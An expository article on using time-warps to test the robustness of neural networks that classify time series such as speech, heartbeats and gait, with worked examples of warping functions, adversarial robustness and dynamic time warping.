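# Time-warping as a robustness test for neural networks on time-series data

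## Time series, neural networks and robustness tests

A time-warp changes the timing of a signal but keeps its values and their order, so some stretches run faster and others slower. Speech is an everyday example. *Time-Warp–Invariant Neuronal Processing* (Gütig and Sompolinsky, 2009) compares two recordings of the word "one" by different men. The glides in the voice's resonant frequencies last only 0.53 times as long in the quicker recording as in the slower one, yet anyone would hear the same word. The rate of speech can also change within a single short word. In "eight", the beginning and end shrink from one speaker to another while the gap in the middle grows considerably.

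Two speakers differ in pitch and accent as well as timing. To isolate timing, researchers stretch or compress one recording by computer. For example, *Encoding sensory and motor patterns as time-invariant trajectories in recurrent neural networks* uses spoken digits at half and twice their original duration.

In use, a neural network that labels spoken words or heartbeats will receive the same pattern at many speeds. One way to test its robustness is therefore to warp the timing of test signals and check whether the output changes when it should not. Most robustness tests for time series instead leave the timing unchanged and add small errors to the measured values, an approach borrowed from image recognition.

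### Signals and networks

A sensor measures something at intervals. A microphone, for example, might record air pressure 16,000 times a second. Each measurement is a sample, and the samples in time order form a time series. A series with several simultaneous measurements, such as sound from two microphones, has several channels. The stored list often contains no clock times. If the interval between samples is constant, a sample's position in the list is enough to tell when it was taken, and most software relies on this.

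A time-series classifier assigns a whole series to one of a fixed set of classes. *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, 2020) uses the standard medical example, a heart recording that the classifier must label healthy or diseased. A forecaster predicts the next values of a series from its past. A word spoken slowly is still the same word, so slowing the recording should not change a classifier's output, whereas the right forecast for a slowed signal is itself slower.

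A neural network performs either task with a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. In a classifier, the last layer outputs a probability for each class, and the most probable class is the prediction. During training, an algorithm measures the error on examples with known answers using a loss function, computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient), and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The same method gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input samples, which an attacker uses to decide how to alter them.

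Convolutional networks slide short filters along the series. For example, a filter of length three with the values 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 replaces each sample with the average of itself and its two neighbours. Training produces more useful values. Each filter produces a new series, which a pooling step then condenses, often by averaging over the whole length. Because the filter keeps the same weights at every position, a pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs. Ismail Fawaz calls such filters invariant across the time dimension. This holds for position but not for speed, because a filter that spans a whole pattern covers only half of it when the pattern is stretched to twice its length.

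Recurrent networks process a series one sample at a time and keep a running summary, the hidden state. At step t the network computes h(t) = f(W·x(t) + U·h(t−1) + b), where x(t) is the new sample, h(t−1) is the previous state, W, U and b are weights, and f is a nonlinear function such as the hyperbolic tangent. A word drawn out to twice its length therefore updates the state twice as many times. Plain recurrent networks also have difficulty using information from many steps back. Pagliaro and Anzalone (2026), in *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning*, give the example of a network that can use information from five steps back but has difficulty at fifty. The long short-term memory network of 1997 reduces this problem with gates that control what the state keeps, forgets and passes on. Pagliaro and Anzalone also write that the ordinary forms of recurrent networks, convolutional networks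 and transformers (which relate every sample to every other) all assume a constant interval between samples.

### Local robustness

At CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, operators use a convolutional network to help line up bent crystals that steer stray particles away from the beam. The network takes a two-channel record of beam losses while a crystal rotates and labels each window of it as showing good alignment, a misleading partial effect, or neither. A wrong label can stop the scan at a poor angle or force a repeat. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, therefore asked whether the label would survive every plausible small disturbance. Leaving aside the preprocessing that they include, the property is:

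for every disturbance δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, the network f gives x + δ the same label as x.

This is called local robustness because it concerns the neighbourhood of one input x. That neighbourhood, all the signals x + δ that the condition allows, is an ℓp ball of radius ε, where p determines how we measure the size of δ. The size is the largest absolute difference under ℓ∞ and the square root of the sum of squared differences under ℓ2.

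If the four-sample signal x = (1, 3, 2, 0) is disturbed to (1.3, 2.9, 1.6, 0.2), the differences are 0.3, −0.1, −0.4 and 0.2. Their ℓ∞ size is 0.4, and their ℓ2 size is √(0.09 + 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.04) = √0.30, or about 0.55. If ε is 0.5, the disturbed copy lies inside the ℓ∞ ball but outside the ℓ2 ball, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without knowing which ball it refers to.

Suppose a crude classifier outputs "active" whenever the four samples add up to more than 5. The original adds up to 6. The worst disturbance within an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lowers every sample by ε, leaving a total of 6 − 4ε, so the label holds for any ε below 0.25. At ε = 0.3 the classifier can fail, because the signal (0.7, 2.7, 1.7, −0.3) adds up to 4.8.

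A tester who could not do this calculation might try random disturbances and count how often the label stays the same. This evidence is the easiest to gather, but it can be badly misleading. If each sample moves by a random amount drawn uniformly between −0.3 and 0.3, only one disturbance in 1,944 changes this classifier's label, so a hundred random trials would miss the failure about 95% of the time.

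A worst-case test searches for the failure instead. The search program uses the gradient to compute which way to push each sample, and here it would find the bad signal at once. Researchers call such a search an adversarial attack, even when no one hostile is involved, and the signal it finds an adversarial example. Fink and colleagues describe gradient-based attacks as sound but incomplete, meaning that any failure they find is real, but they may miss failures that the gradient does not lead to.

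Only a certificate, a proof that no disturbance in the stated set changes the output, closes that gap. For the crude classifier at ε = 0.2, the proof takes one line (6 − 0.8 = 5.2, which is more than 5) and covers infinitely many signals. The problem is far harder for a network with many layers. Fink and colleagues class it as NP-complete, which roughly means that no known method is fast on every large instance. Research groups nevertheless build tools for it and enter them in a competition, most recently the one reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The CERN team settled for attacks. Their software rescales each window by its own mean and spread before classification, a step that verification tools need special approximations to handle. Further training on adversarial examples then raised the network's accuracy under attack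 by up to 18.6%, without reducing its accuracy on undisturbed signals.

The definition of local robustness also works for changes other than added errors. For time-warping, one can replace the ball around x with a set of time-warped versions of x, and again use random trials, a worst-case search or a proof to test robustness. Choosing this set sensibly requires knowing how much timing varies in practice.

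### Where timing varies

The speed at which people speak words is usually said to vary by a factor of four. *A dynamical pattern recognition model of gamma activity in auditory cortex* (Zavaglia, Canolty and colleagues, 2012) takes this figure from earlier work. Gütig and Sompolinsky give the same ratio for the acoustic cues in natural speech, from twofold compression to twofold dilation. These figures describe extremes, and speed varies less in ordinary reading. In *Language-independent talker-specificity in first-language and second-language speech production by bilingual talkers*, native speakers of Cantonese reading aloud averaged 4.65 syllables a second, excluding pauses, and native speakers of Hebrew averaged 5.25, with a standard deviation of about half a syllable a second within each group. A test that doubles or halves the speed of every recording therefore changes it much more than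 ordinary reading does.

Heart rate data show that the timing variation a network must handle depends heavily on who will use the device. *Inter- and intraindividual variability in daily resting heart rate* (Quer, Gouda and colleagues, 2020) analysed wrist-tracker data from 92,457 American adults. Individual averages ranged from 40 to 109 beats a minute, a 2.7-fold difference, with a mean of 65. Each person's own rate was much steadier. For most people it typically varied by only 3 beats a minute over a week, although about a fifth had at least one week in which it varied by 10 or more. A network that monitors a single patient at rest therefore has far less timing variation to handle than one that must work for new users. Exercise would widen both ranges.

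When people walk faster, their steps quicken and their strides lengthen. Time-warping models only the change in rhythm, which is probably the easier of the two to simulate. In *The COMPWALK-ACL*, a dataset that pools healthy people with patients who have injured a knee ligament, participants averaged about 88 steps a minute at a slow pace, 107 at a normal one and 127 at a fast one. From slow to fast, the step rate rose by 43%, but walking speed doubled, from 0.88 to 1.80 metres a second, because strides also lengthened by 44%. Speeding up a recording of slow walking would therefore reproduce the rhythm of a brisk walk but get the size of the movements wrong.

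Ordinary test data may not reveal the problem. *A public dataset of treadmill walking kinematics and kinetics at steady speeds* (Le Goff, Chorin and colleagues, 2026) reports that most existing gait datasets record people at whatever pace they choose and rarely include standard slower speeds, even though the people clinics see walk slowly. Its dataset covers 45 healthy adults walking on a treadmill at six set speeds between 0.6 and 1.6 metres a second. A network trained and tested on people walking at a comfortable pace could score very well and still fail on a frail patient.

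Machine signals can also be warped. When a motor slows under load, each turn takes longer and the vibration pattern stretches. Recording equipment alone can also warp a signal. A sensor clock that runs slow by 50 parts per million falls more than four seconds behind in a day. If a recorder drops some samples and closes up the gap, the stored signal jumps forward at that point. Pagliaro and Anzalone list several causes of uneven sampling in scientific data, including weather, lost transmissions from spacecraft, and hospital records that staff update only when something happens. Software that treats unevenly spaced samples as evenly spaced unintentionally warps the series.

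### From alignment to attacks

Speech engineers were the first to deal with time-warping. In the late 1960s and the 1970s they wrote algorithms that align a spoken word with a stored template. This work led to dynamic time warping (DTW), which finds the order-preserving alignment of two series with the smallest total distance. Hidden Markov models, which describe speech as random moves between hidden states, became popular for speech recognition in the 1980s. DTW stayed in use in data mining, where the standard method for many years was to give a new series the label of its nearest known example, as measured by DTW. Deep networks came late to time-series classification. Ismail Fawaz observes that a 2017 comparison of 18 classification algorithms on 85 datasets included none. Research on the robustness of deep time-series classifiers grew quickly from 2019 and has since returned to alignment.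 *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) presents robustness certificates in terms of DTW for networks that detect anomalies.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) applied two attacks from image recognition to a residual network, a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers. Their work did not involve alignment. They knew of only one earlier attack on a time-series classifier, which other researchers had tested on a nearest-neighbour method with DTW, using a single simulated dataset.

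The fast gradient sign method, the simpler of the borrowed attacks, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each sample and moves the sample by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. In the four-sample example above, where the score is a plain sum, this single step would produce the worst disturbance. In a deep network, which is not a plain sum, one step can miss the worst disturbance. The basic iterative method takes many smaller steps and, after each, moves any sample that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues set ε to 0.1.

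Across 85 public datasets, the single-step attack cut the network's accuracy by 43.2% on average and the iterative one by 56.89%. On Ham, a dataset of food measurements, accuracy fell from 80% to 21%. On another dataset, a change too slight to notice made the network classify cheap Robusta coffee as the more expensive Arabica. The attacks failed only on DiatomSizeReduction, where the network's accuracy was already just 30%. Short series were harder to attack, which Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attribute to the attacker having fewer samples to alter. The crude classifier is also harder to attack on short series, since its total can shift by ε for each sample.

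Both attacks change the values of the samples but not their positions in time. The large losses of accuracy therefore show that these networks are fragile under carefully chosen noise, but not how they would handle slow speech or a fast heartbeat. Noise is still the common choice for robustness tests. In their 2026 work at CERN, Fink and colleagues allowed disturbances that closely follow the physics of the detectors, with one component shared by both channels and another separate for each. These disturbances also change only the size of the readings.

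## What a time-warp is, exactly

A function γ, called the warping function, describes a time-warp. For each time t in the new signal, γ(t) is the time in the original signal x to copy from, so the new signal is x(γ(t)). If γ(3) = 2, the new signal's value at three seconds is the original's value at two seconds. The displacement is τ(t) = γ(t) − t, which is −1 second in this example. The slope γ′(t) is the local speed. Where it equals 2, one second of the new signal covers two seconds of the original.

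Papers on warping often use the inverse of γ, which gives the time at which each original moment appears in the warped copy. Martinez Lopez (2023), in *Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis*, gives an example that maps moment t of a one-second signal to 1.6t in the first half and to 0.6 + 0.4t in the second. The first half of the original fills 0.8 seconds of the copy, and the second half the remaining 0.2. In terms of γ, the local speed is 1/1.6 = 0.625 up to 0.8 seconds and 1/0.4 = 2.5 afterwards, so reading 1.6 as a speed would swap the slow and fast parts. Sign conventions also differ between papers. Andén and Mallat (2013), in *Deep Scattering Spectrum*, write the warped signal as x(t − τ(t)), which makes a positive displacement a delay.

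### Conditions on the warping function

The most careful definitions come from functional data analysis, the branch of statistics that treats a whole curve as one observation. Children's growth is a standard example. The growth spurt comes at different ages in different children, and averaging their growth curves without allowing for this gives a mean curve that lacks features the individual curves share. *Simulation of warping processes with applications to temperature data* (2026) makes this point about the well-known Berkeley growth data. It defines a warping function on the interval from 0 to 1 as a continuous, strictly increasing function γ with γ(0) = 0 and γ(1) = 1.

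The word "increasing" rules out time running backwards. *Review of Functional Data Analysis* (2015) explains that time flows only forward, but also mentions a model of house prices in which a fall in prices corresponds to time in reverse. That exception doesn't extend to speech or heartbeats, since a word played backwards is no longer the same word. "Strictly" also rules out pauses, where γ stays flat and the copy holds one value. A robustness test can allow pauses because they don't change the order of events. However, they complicate undoing a warp, because a single moment of the original corresponds to a whole stretch of the copy.

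γ must be continuous, or the copy would skip part of the original. A jump from 2 to 3, for example, would leave out one second. Xia (2024), in *A Note on Clark's Conjecture on Time-Warped Bandlimited Signals*, combines these conditions for signals without beginning or end: a γ that runs in one direction has an inverse on the whole time line exactly when it is continuous, strictly monotone and reaches every moment.

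Fixed endpoints keep the warp inside the recording, as *Combined Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variations in Functional Data* (2016) points out, so the copy never needs values from before the start or after the end. They also make the average local speed exactly 1, because the local speeds over a recording of length T add up to γ(T) − γ(0) = T. *Temporal Transformer Networks* (Lohit, Wang and Turaga, 2019) therefore compares γ′ to a probability density, which is also positive and has a fixed total. Every fast stretch must be offset by a slow one. Such a warp can lengthen the gap in "eight" by shortening the sounds around it, but it cannot represent someone who speaks slowly throughout.

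That requires a free endpoint. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Warp Time?*, let time start at zero with no upper limit and require only that γ be increasing and differentiable. *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation* (2015) lets the boundary behaviour depend on the context, which also seems right for robustness tests.

Authors differ most on how smooth γ must be. *Shape-Preserving Treatment Effects for Functional Outcomes* (2026) requires absolute continuity, which means that γ can be recovered by integrating its local speed, but still allows that speed to change abruptly. Lohit and colleagues require a derivative everywhere, which excludes the corner in Martinez Lopez's example. *Addressing Phase Discrepancies in Functional Data* (2025) requires two derivatives, so that the speed itself has a well-defined rate of change. The physical cause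 of the warp is the best guide to which condition to choose. A motor with a heavy flywheel cannot change speed instantly, whereas a speaker can go from a held vowel to a quick consonant with hardly any transition.

Warps that are strictly increasing, continuous and keep the endpoints fixed form a group. Doing nothing is a warp, applying one warp after another gives a warp, and every warp has an inverse. Warping therefore sorts signals into families whose members differ only in timing. *Shape-Preserving Treatment Effects for Functional Outcomes* puts it this way: "Phase is when, amplitude is what." These families are so broad that a click lasting a hundredth of a second and a swell lasting nearly a whole second belong to the same one if both rise smoothly to the same height and fall back to zero. Few classifiers should give the same answer for both, so a robustness test needs a limit on how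 large the warp may be.

### The size of a warp

One can measure a warp by its largest displacement, max |τ|, or by the largest deviation of its local speed from 1, max |γ′ − 1|. Since γ′ = 1 + τ′, the second measure is the steepest slope of the displacement. A warp can be large by one measure and small by the other.

If a recording starts one second late but is otherwise undistorted, its displacement is one second throughout and its speed stays at 1. The warp τ(t) = 0.01 sin(20πt) is a wobble that repeats ten times a second. It moves no moment by more than 10 milliseconds, but the slope of τ reaches 0.01 × 20π ≈ 0.63, so the local speed varies between 0.37 and 1.63. A 20-millisecond limit on displacement would allow the wobble and exclude the late start, while a 10% limit on speed change would do the reverse. Over a long recording, even a tiny speed error, such as that of a slow sensor clock,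 adds up to a large displacement.

In *Group Invariant Scattering*, Mallat (2011) measures a warp's distance from no warp as the sum of the largest displacement, the displacement's largest slope and its largest second derivative. For a representation that shifts leave unchanged, he drops the displacement term. For audio, Andén and Mallat keep only the slope and require its absolute value to stay below 1. This keeps the local speed between 0 and 2, so time never runs backwards. The same reasoning suggests that speed is the better measure for a convolutional network that averages over the whole recording, since its output depends little on position. If training has made a network's output depend on a heartbeat being at the centre of its window, displacement matters too.

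If both endpoints are fixed, limiting the speed also limits the displacement. The displacement starts and ends at zero, so it cannot exceed half the recording's length times the largest deviation from normal speed. In a ten-second recording whose speed stays within 10% of normal, no moment moves by more than half a second. Limiting the displacement does not limit the speed, as the wobble shows.

The speed deviation is also larger for double speed (1) than for half speed (0.5). A limit of 0.5 would therefore allow speeds from 0.5 to 1.5, which covers all of the slow side of natural speech's fourfold range but only part of the fast side. Testers who want to treat halving and doubling equally can limit the logarithm of the speed instead.

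### Warping sampled data

A stored signal has values only at positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, while γ usually points somewhere between them. The simplest remedy is linear interpolation. For position 2.3, the software takes 70% of sample 2 and 30% of sample 3. In general, with τ in units of samples, the weight of original sample j in output sample i is

P(i, j) = max(0, 1 − |i + τ(i) − j|).

The weight is 1 if the reading position i + τ(i) falls exactly on sample j, and it decreases linearly to 0 at a distance of one sample. These weights form a matrix P, and the warped signal is the product Px. Lohit and colleagues use the same weights in their network, and *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* uses them in VeriS, its method for proving robustness.

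In this example, the signal is x = [0, 2, 4, 0] and the displacements are z·[0, 0.5, 0.5, 0], where z runs from 0 (no warp) to 1 (the full warp). Each row of weights below is a row of P.

| Output sample | Position read | Weights on the four original samples | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 + 0.5z | 0, 1 − 0.5z, 0.5z, 0 | 2 + z |
| 3 | 3 + 0.5z | 0, 0, 1 − 0.5z, 0.5z | 4 − 2z |
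| 4 | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

The full warp gives [0, 3, 2, 0]. The peak of 4 has disappeared because no output sample is taken exactly at position 3. This can happen only with sampled signals, since a warp of a continuous signal keeps every value. The inverse warp does not restore the peak. It samples the new signal at positions 1, 1.67, 2.5 and 4, which gives [0, 2, 2.5, 0], with a peak of 2.5 instead of 4. Warps of stored data therefore have only approximate inverses, and the approximation improves as the samples become denser relative to the features of the signal. Lohit and colleagues explicitly assume dense enough sampling for recordings of human movement, where they consider 20 frames a second plenty for most actions.

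For a given set of displacements, P is linear in x. Doubling the signal doubles the warped signal, and warping the sum of two signals gives the sum of the two warped signals. The weights depend only on the displacements, so the same matrix can warp every signal of the same length.

The output is not linear in the displacement. In the example it changes linearly with z only because each reading stays between the same two samples. With no displacement, the second output sample is 2. With a displacement of 1.5, it is read at position 3.5, halfway between 4 and 0, so its value is again 2. A displacement of 0.75 gives 3.5, because the reading passes over the peak on the way, whereas a linear response would give 2 there as well. With added errors, half the error always makes half the change. With a warp, a tester who checks only the smallest and largest displacements knows little about those in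 between.

### Common families

Most tests use a family of warping functions with one or two adjustable numbers, and few use arbitrary functions. Each family has its own condition for keeping events in order.

| Family | Formula | Endpoints | Events stay in order if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rescaling | γ(t) = αt | the end moves unless α = 1 | α > 0 |
| Sinusoidal | τ(t) = A sin(2πkt/T), k a whole number | fixed | 2πk·\|A\| < T |
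| Gaussian bump | τ(t) = A exp(−(t − m)²/2s²) | almost fixed if the bump is far from both ends | \|A\| < 1.65s |
| Piecewise linear | γ′ constant on each piece | fixed if the speeds average 1 | every speed is positive |
| Smooth curve through knots | γ′ follows a smooth curve through random heights near 1 | fixed after rescaling | the curve stays above 0 |

Uniform rescaling is the simplest model of a slow speaker or a fast heartbeat. Tallec and Ollivier give the example of a network that receives a new character only every ten steps, or α = 0.1. Rescaling causes a problem for networks with a fixed input length. If a one-second word is played at half speed, a one-second window holds only its first half. At double speed, the word ends halfway through the window, and the tester has to fill the rest. Test results therefore depend partly on how the tester cuts or pads the rescaled signals.

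A sinusoidal warp speeds up and slows down in turn, and the more often it does so, the smaller the displacement must be to keep events in order. In a one-second recording, a single cycle can move events by up to 159 milliseconds, whereas ten cycles allow only 16. *Data Augmentation of Wearable Sensor Data for Parkinson's Disease Monitoring* (Um, Pfister and colleagues, 2017) used random curves of this kind. A Gaussian bump hardly moves events far from its centre, m, so it is a natural model for a single early or late event, such as one premature heartbeat. With a positive A, the event that was at m + A now occurs at m, and the copy runs fast before m and slow after it.

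Piecewise linear warps allow sudden changes of speed. The best-known version is window warping, which stretches one randomly placed window to twice its length or shrinks it to half (Iwana and Uchida, 2020, *An empirical survey of data augmentation for time series classification*). If the window covers 100 of 1,000 samples, the series grows to 1,100 or shrinks to 950, and resampling it to 1,000 slightly changes the speed of the rest of the series. Tallec and Ollivier use a piecewise linear warp on text, repeating each character a random number of times.

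For smooth random warps, Iwana and Uchida describe a cubic spline, a curve made of cubic pieces, through knots whose heights come from a normal distribution with mean 1. Because the heights centre on 1, one can treat the curve as a local speed, sum it to get γ, and rescale the result so that the end stays in place. However, some heights can be negative. This happens at fewer than one knot in three million with a standard deviation of 0.2, but at about one in 44 with 0.5. The spline can also dip below zero between two positive knots.

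Some constructions guarantee that the warp γ never decreases. *Addressing Phase Discrepancies in Functional Data* builds γ from standard spline pieces and restricts their coefficients so that γ always increases. Lohit and colleagues let a network output arbitrary numbers, then square them, scale them to the right total and add them up, so no step can be negative. Commonly used generators, such as the augmentation library *Rapid Augmentations for Time Series (RATS)* (2026), typically offer warps of the whole series or of one random window.

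### Changes that resemble warps

A constant shift, γ(t) = t + c, keeps the samples in order and has a local speed of 1 everywhere. It satisfies the loosest definition of a warp but not the one with fixed endpoints. Andén and Mallat describe it as a pure translation without deformation. Cropping a recording at a random point, which Iwana and Uchida call slicing, shifts the recording and discards part of it. Passing a test with shifts is weak evidence of robustness to warps in general, because a shift doesn't change the pattern's duration.

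Resampling represents the same signal at a different sampling rate. Um and colleagues recorded wrist movements 62.5 times a second and resampled them to 120 to deal with irregular sampling. A minute of data grew from 3,750 samples to 7,200. A patient's tremor kept the same frequency in real time, but each shake took up nearly twice as many samples. A network that receives only the samples cannot distinguish the resampled recording from one of a patient moving at 52% of the original speed. Whether resampling counts as a warp therefore depends on whether the software accounts for the time between samples.

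With audio, it also matters whether the tester warped the waveform or a spectrogram, which records how much energy each frequency band contains at each moment. Stretching a waveform shifts every frequency in proportion to its value, as Andén and Mallat show, so playing a voice at half speed lowers it by an octave. Even a 1% stretch moves a component at 100 hertz by 1 hertz and one at 5,000 hertz by 50. People who speak slowly do not sound deeper, so pitch-preserving software changes durations while keeping the frequencies the same. Warping a spectrogram in time does something similar. The speech method SpecAugment, which Iwana and Uchida include in their survey, does this. A spectrogram is itself a time series with one channel per band, so this is a time-warp of the spectrogram but not of the waveform. Frequency warping stretches the frequency axis and leaves the timing unchanged.

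The word "jitter" also has two meanings. To an engineer, timestamp jitter means small, independent errors in when each sample was taken. In the literature on data augmentation, jittering means adding random noise to the values. Iwana and Uchida's survey and *LEAVES* (2022), a method that learns how to augment sensor data, both define it this way. Only timestamp jitter concerns timing, and it produces a very rough warp. If each timestamp is wrong by up to 0.4 of a sampling interval, the samples stay in order, but the spacing between neighbours can vary from 0.2 to 1.8 intervals, so even small displacements can cause large deviations in speed.

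Shuffling segments breaks the rule that events must stay in order. Um and colleagues cut one-minute recordings into pieces and rearranged them, because the position of a tremor within an arbitrary window has no meaning. They used time-warping for the same purpose. Both methods were reasonable for their task, but only time-warping keeps the movements in order. Iwana and Uchida warn that shuffling does not preserve dependencies over time. In a heart recording, it could put the end of a beat before its beginning.

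Inserting and deleting samples are borderline cases. If an inserted sample repeats its neighbour, the signal pauses and γ is flat for one step. If it has a new value, the insertion changes more than the timing. Tallec and Ollivier still count inserting zeros between characters as a warp, because they picture the original as brief events separated by silence, which the zeros lengthen. Deleting a sample makes γ jump. Martinez Lopez lists the random removal of data separately from warping and calls it occlusion. This separation seems right for a robustness test, since deletion can remove the event that the network is supposed to recognise.

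### Reversed order, lost detail and separate channels

Nothing in the formula for P prevents time from running backwards. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* illustrates the matrix with the displacements [0, 2, 0, −2], which turn [1, 2, 3, 4] into [1, 4, 3, 2]. The last three samples appear in reverse. To keep the order, the displacement must never fall by more than one sample from one position to the next:

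τ(i + 1) ≥ τ(i) − 1.

This is the condition γ′ ≥ 0 in discrete form. In the example, the displacement falls by 2 twice. Halving the pattern gives [0, 1, 0, −1], which reads positions 1, 3, 3 and 3, so the signal pauses instead of reversing. Shrinking a valid warp towards zero always preserves the order, because the result is a weighted average of γ and the ordinary clock, neither of which runs backward. Checking the largest version of a pattern is therefore enough. A reversed signal may belong to another class, so a network that changes its answer on one is not necessarily wrong.

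Another example from the same work uses the displacements [0.2, −1.3, 0.4, −1.2]. The reading positions are 1.2, 0.7, 3.4 and 2.8, so time runs backwards twice. Position 0.7 also lies before the first sample, so its interpolation weights add up to 0.7 instead of 1, as if the recording were preceded by a zero. A steady temperature record of 20 degrees would contain a reading of 14 after this warp. Fixed endpoints together with the order condition exclude such cases. With free endpoints, the software can avoid the false zero by repeating the first or last value, or the tester can start from a longer recording.

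Compression can destroy detail even when γ satisfies every condition. Samples taken 100 times a second can represent only frequencies below 50 hertz. A 30-hertz vibration played at double speed becomes a 60-hertz one, which at this sampling rate looks exactly like a 40-hertz one, an error called aliasing. An extreme case is the signal [1, −1, 1, −1, …]. At double speed the software reads every second sample and gets [1, 1, 1, …], so the fastest possible oscillation becomes a constant. Interpolation does not help, because the readings fall exactly on existing samples. Filtering out the high frequencies first avoids the false pattern but also removes the detail.

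A warped signal needs a sampling rate proportional to its local speed, so where the copy runs three times as fast, it needs three times as many samples a second. *Instantaneous Bandwidth Estimation from Level-Crossing Samples via LSTM-based Encoder-Decoder Architecture* (2024) describes a reconstruction method, developed by the engineer James Clark and colleagues, in which γ′ is the sampling rate required at each moment. Tallec and Ollivier's argument about networks has a similar limit. It covers warps that stretch time, but not those that make events happen too fast for the network's steps.

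Strictly speaking, no constant sampling rate is enough to capture a signal exactly after most uneven warps. Clark conjectured that if a signal contains no frequencies above some limit, its warped version has such a limit only when γ is a uniform rescaling, possibly with a shift. Xia proved this for nearly all the formulas people use for γ. Lebedev (2012), in *On L²-functions with bounded spectrum*, reports a related theorem by Azizi, Cochran and McDonald that, among all continuous, invertible γ, only uniform rescalings, possibly with a shift, leave every frequency-limited signal with a frequency limit. A gentle warp may still do very little practical damage, since these theorems concern whether any energy lies beyond the limit, not how much. But a tester who compresses a signal strongly should check what remains of it before blaming the network for a wrong answer.

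A signal with several channels can be warped with one γ for all of them or a separate γ for each. Lohit and colleagues apply one γ to all the joints of a moving body, so a step stays aligned with the arm swing that accompanies it. *LEAVES* gives each channel its own random knots, so the channels can fall out of alignment, which can change the signal's meaning. For example, when two microphones are 20 centimetres apart, a sound reaches them at most about 0.6 milliseconds apart, and the delay indicates the sound's direction. If the two displacements differ by a millisecond, the delay can become too long for a sound from any direction. Separate warps make sense when each sensor has its own clock and the clocks drift. But they form a much larger set of changes than x(γ(t)) with a single γ, so a network that withstands a shared warp may well fail when the channels are warped separately.

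## Dynamic time warping and other distances that allow for timing

A tester who warps a signal starts with x and chooses γ. Speech engineers in the 1960s instead had two recordings and needed to find the γ that relates them. Their machines compared an unknown word with a stored template for each word in the vocabulary and picked the closest. Comparing the recordings sample by sample worked badly, because a small difference in rhythm can put a vowel in one recording opposite a consonant in the other. Stretching the whole word to the template's length helped, but this corrects only the average speed, not uneven changes such as those in the word "eight".

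Taras Vintsyuk, a speech researcher in Kyiv, published a solution in 1968 in "Speech discrimination by dynamic programming". MARUM's *Background to Pattern Matching and Alignment via DTW*, a guide from a marine research centre in Bremen, lists the article among the first on the technique. The article remained largely unknown outside the Soviet Union until the 1980s. Hiroaki Sakoe and Seibi Chiba, at the Japanese company NEC, arrived at the same idea independently. Their *Dynamic Programming Algorithm Optimization for Spoken Word Recognition* (1978) describes a search for the warping function that makes two words coincide as closely as possible. The remaining difference is the distance between the words.

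### Filling in the table

Dynamic programming solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. Here the smaller problem is to align only the first i samples of x with the first j samples of y. If C(i, j) is the lowest possible cost of doing so, then

C(i, j) = d(xᵢ, yⱼ) + min{ C(i−1, j−1), C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1) },

where d is the difference between two samples, usually squared. The three earlier cells correspond to the three ways of reaching the pair (i, j): both series advance by one sample, only x advances, or only y advances. Neither series ever moves backwards.

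The table below gives C(i, j) for x = (0, 3, 1, 1) and y = (0, 0, 3, 1), a copy of x delayed by one sample.

| | y₁ = 0 | y₂ = 0 | y₃ = 3 | y₄ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | **0** | **0** | 9 | 10 |
| x₂ = 3 | 9 | 9 | **0** | 4 |
| x₃ = 1 | 10 | 10 | 4 | **0** |
| x₄ = 1 | 11 | 11 | 8 | **0** |

Cells in the first row have only a left-hand neighbour, so each adds its d to the value on its left, giving 0, 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 9 = 9 and 9 + 1 = 10. In row 2, column 3, the samples are both 3, so d is 0. The three earlier cells hold 0, 9 and 9, and adding the smallest to d gives 0. In row 3, column 3, the samples are 1 and 3, so d is 4. The smallest earlier value is again 0, so the result is 4. The bottom right cell holds the DTW distance, which is 0.

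We trace the alignment path, in bold, by starting at that corner and repeatedly stepping back to the earlier cell that gave the minimum. The path is (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4), (4, 4). It matches the first sample of x with the first two samples of y, so the copy pauses there, and it matches the peaks with each other. The path is a sampled version of γ. It matches the copy's third sample with the original's second, a displacement of −1.

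The diagonal path matches each sample with the one at the same position. Its squared differences here add up to 0 + 9 + 4 + 0 = 13, the square of the ordinary ℓ2 distance. When the two series have equal length, the diagonal is always a candidate path, so the DTW total cannot exceed the squared ℓ2 distance. Many authors take the square root of the DTW total to make it comparable with the ℓ2 distance.

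Two series of four samples have 63 possible alignment paths, and two series of ten samples have 1,462,563. Dynamic time warping is practical because it finds the best path by filling in a table, which has only 100 cells for two series of ten samples. The computation still grows with the product of the two lengths, so two series of 1,000 samples need a million cells.

*Exact indexing of dynamic time warping* (Keogh and Ratanamahatana, 2004) compares DTW with the ℓ2 distance on an artificial dataset in which each series contains a plateau, a rising ramp or a falling ramp, with random start and length. Each series received the label of its nearest neighbour among 29 others. The error rate was 27.3% with the ℓ2 distance and 2.7% with DTW, but DTW took about 230 times as long to compute.

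### Limits on the path

Unrestricted alignment can match a tiny part of one series with most of the other. Sakoe and Chiba limited this with a band around the diagonal, which allows a match between xᵢ and yⱼ only if |i − j| ≤ w. The band thus limits the warp's displacement. Their tests on spoken digits used samples 18 milliseconds apart and w = 6, so no moment could move by more than 108 milliseconds. At w = 0, only the diagonal remains, and DTW becomes the ordinary sample-by-sample distance. Aligning the delayed copy above requires w = 1.

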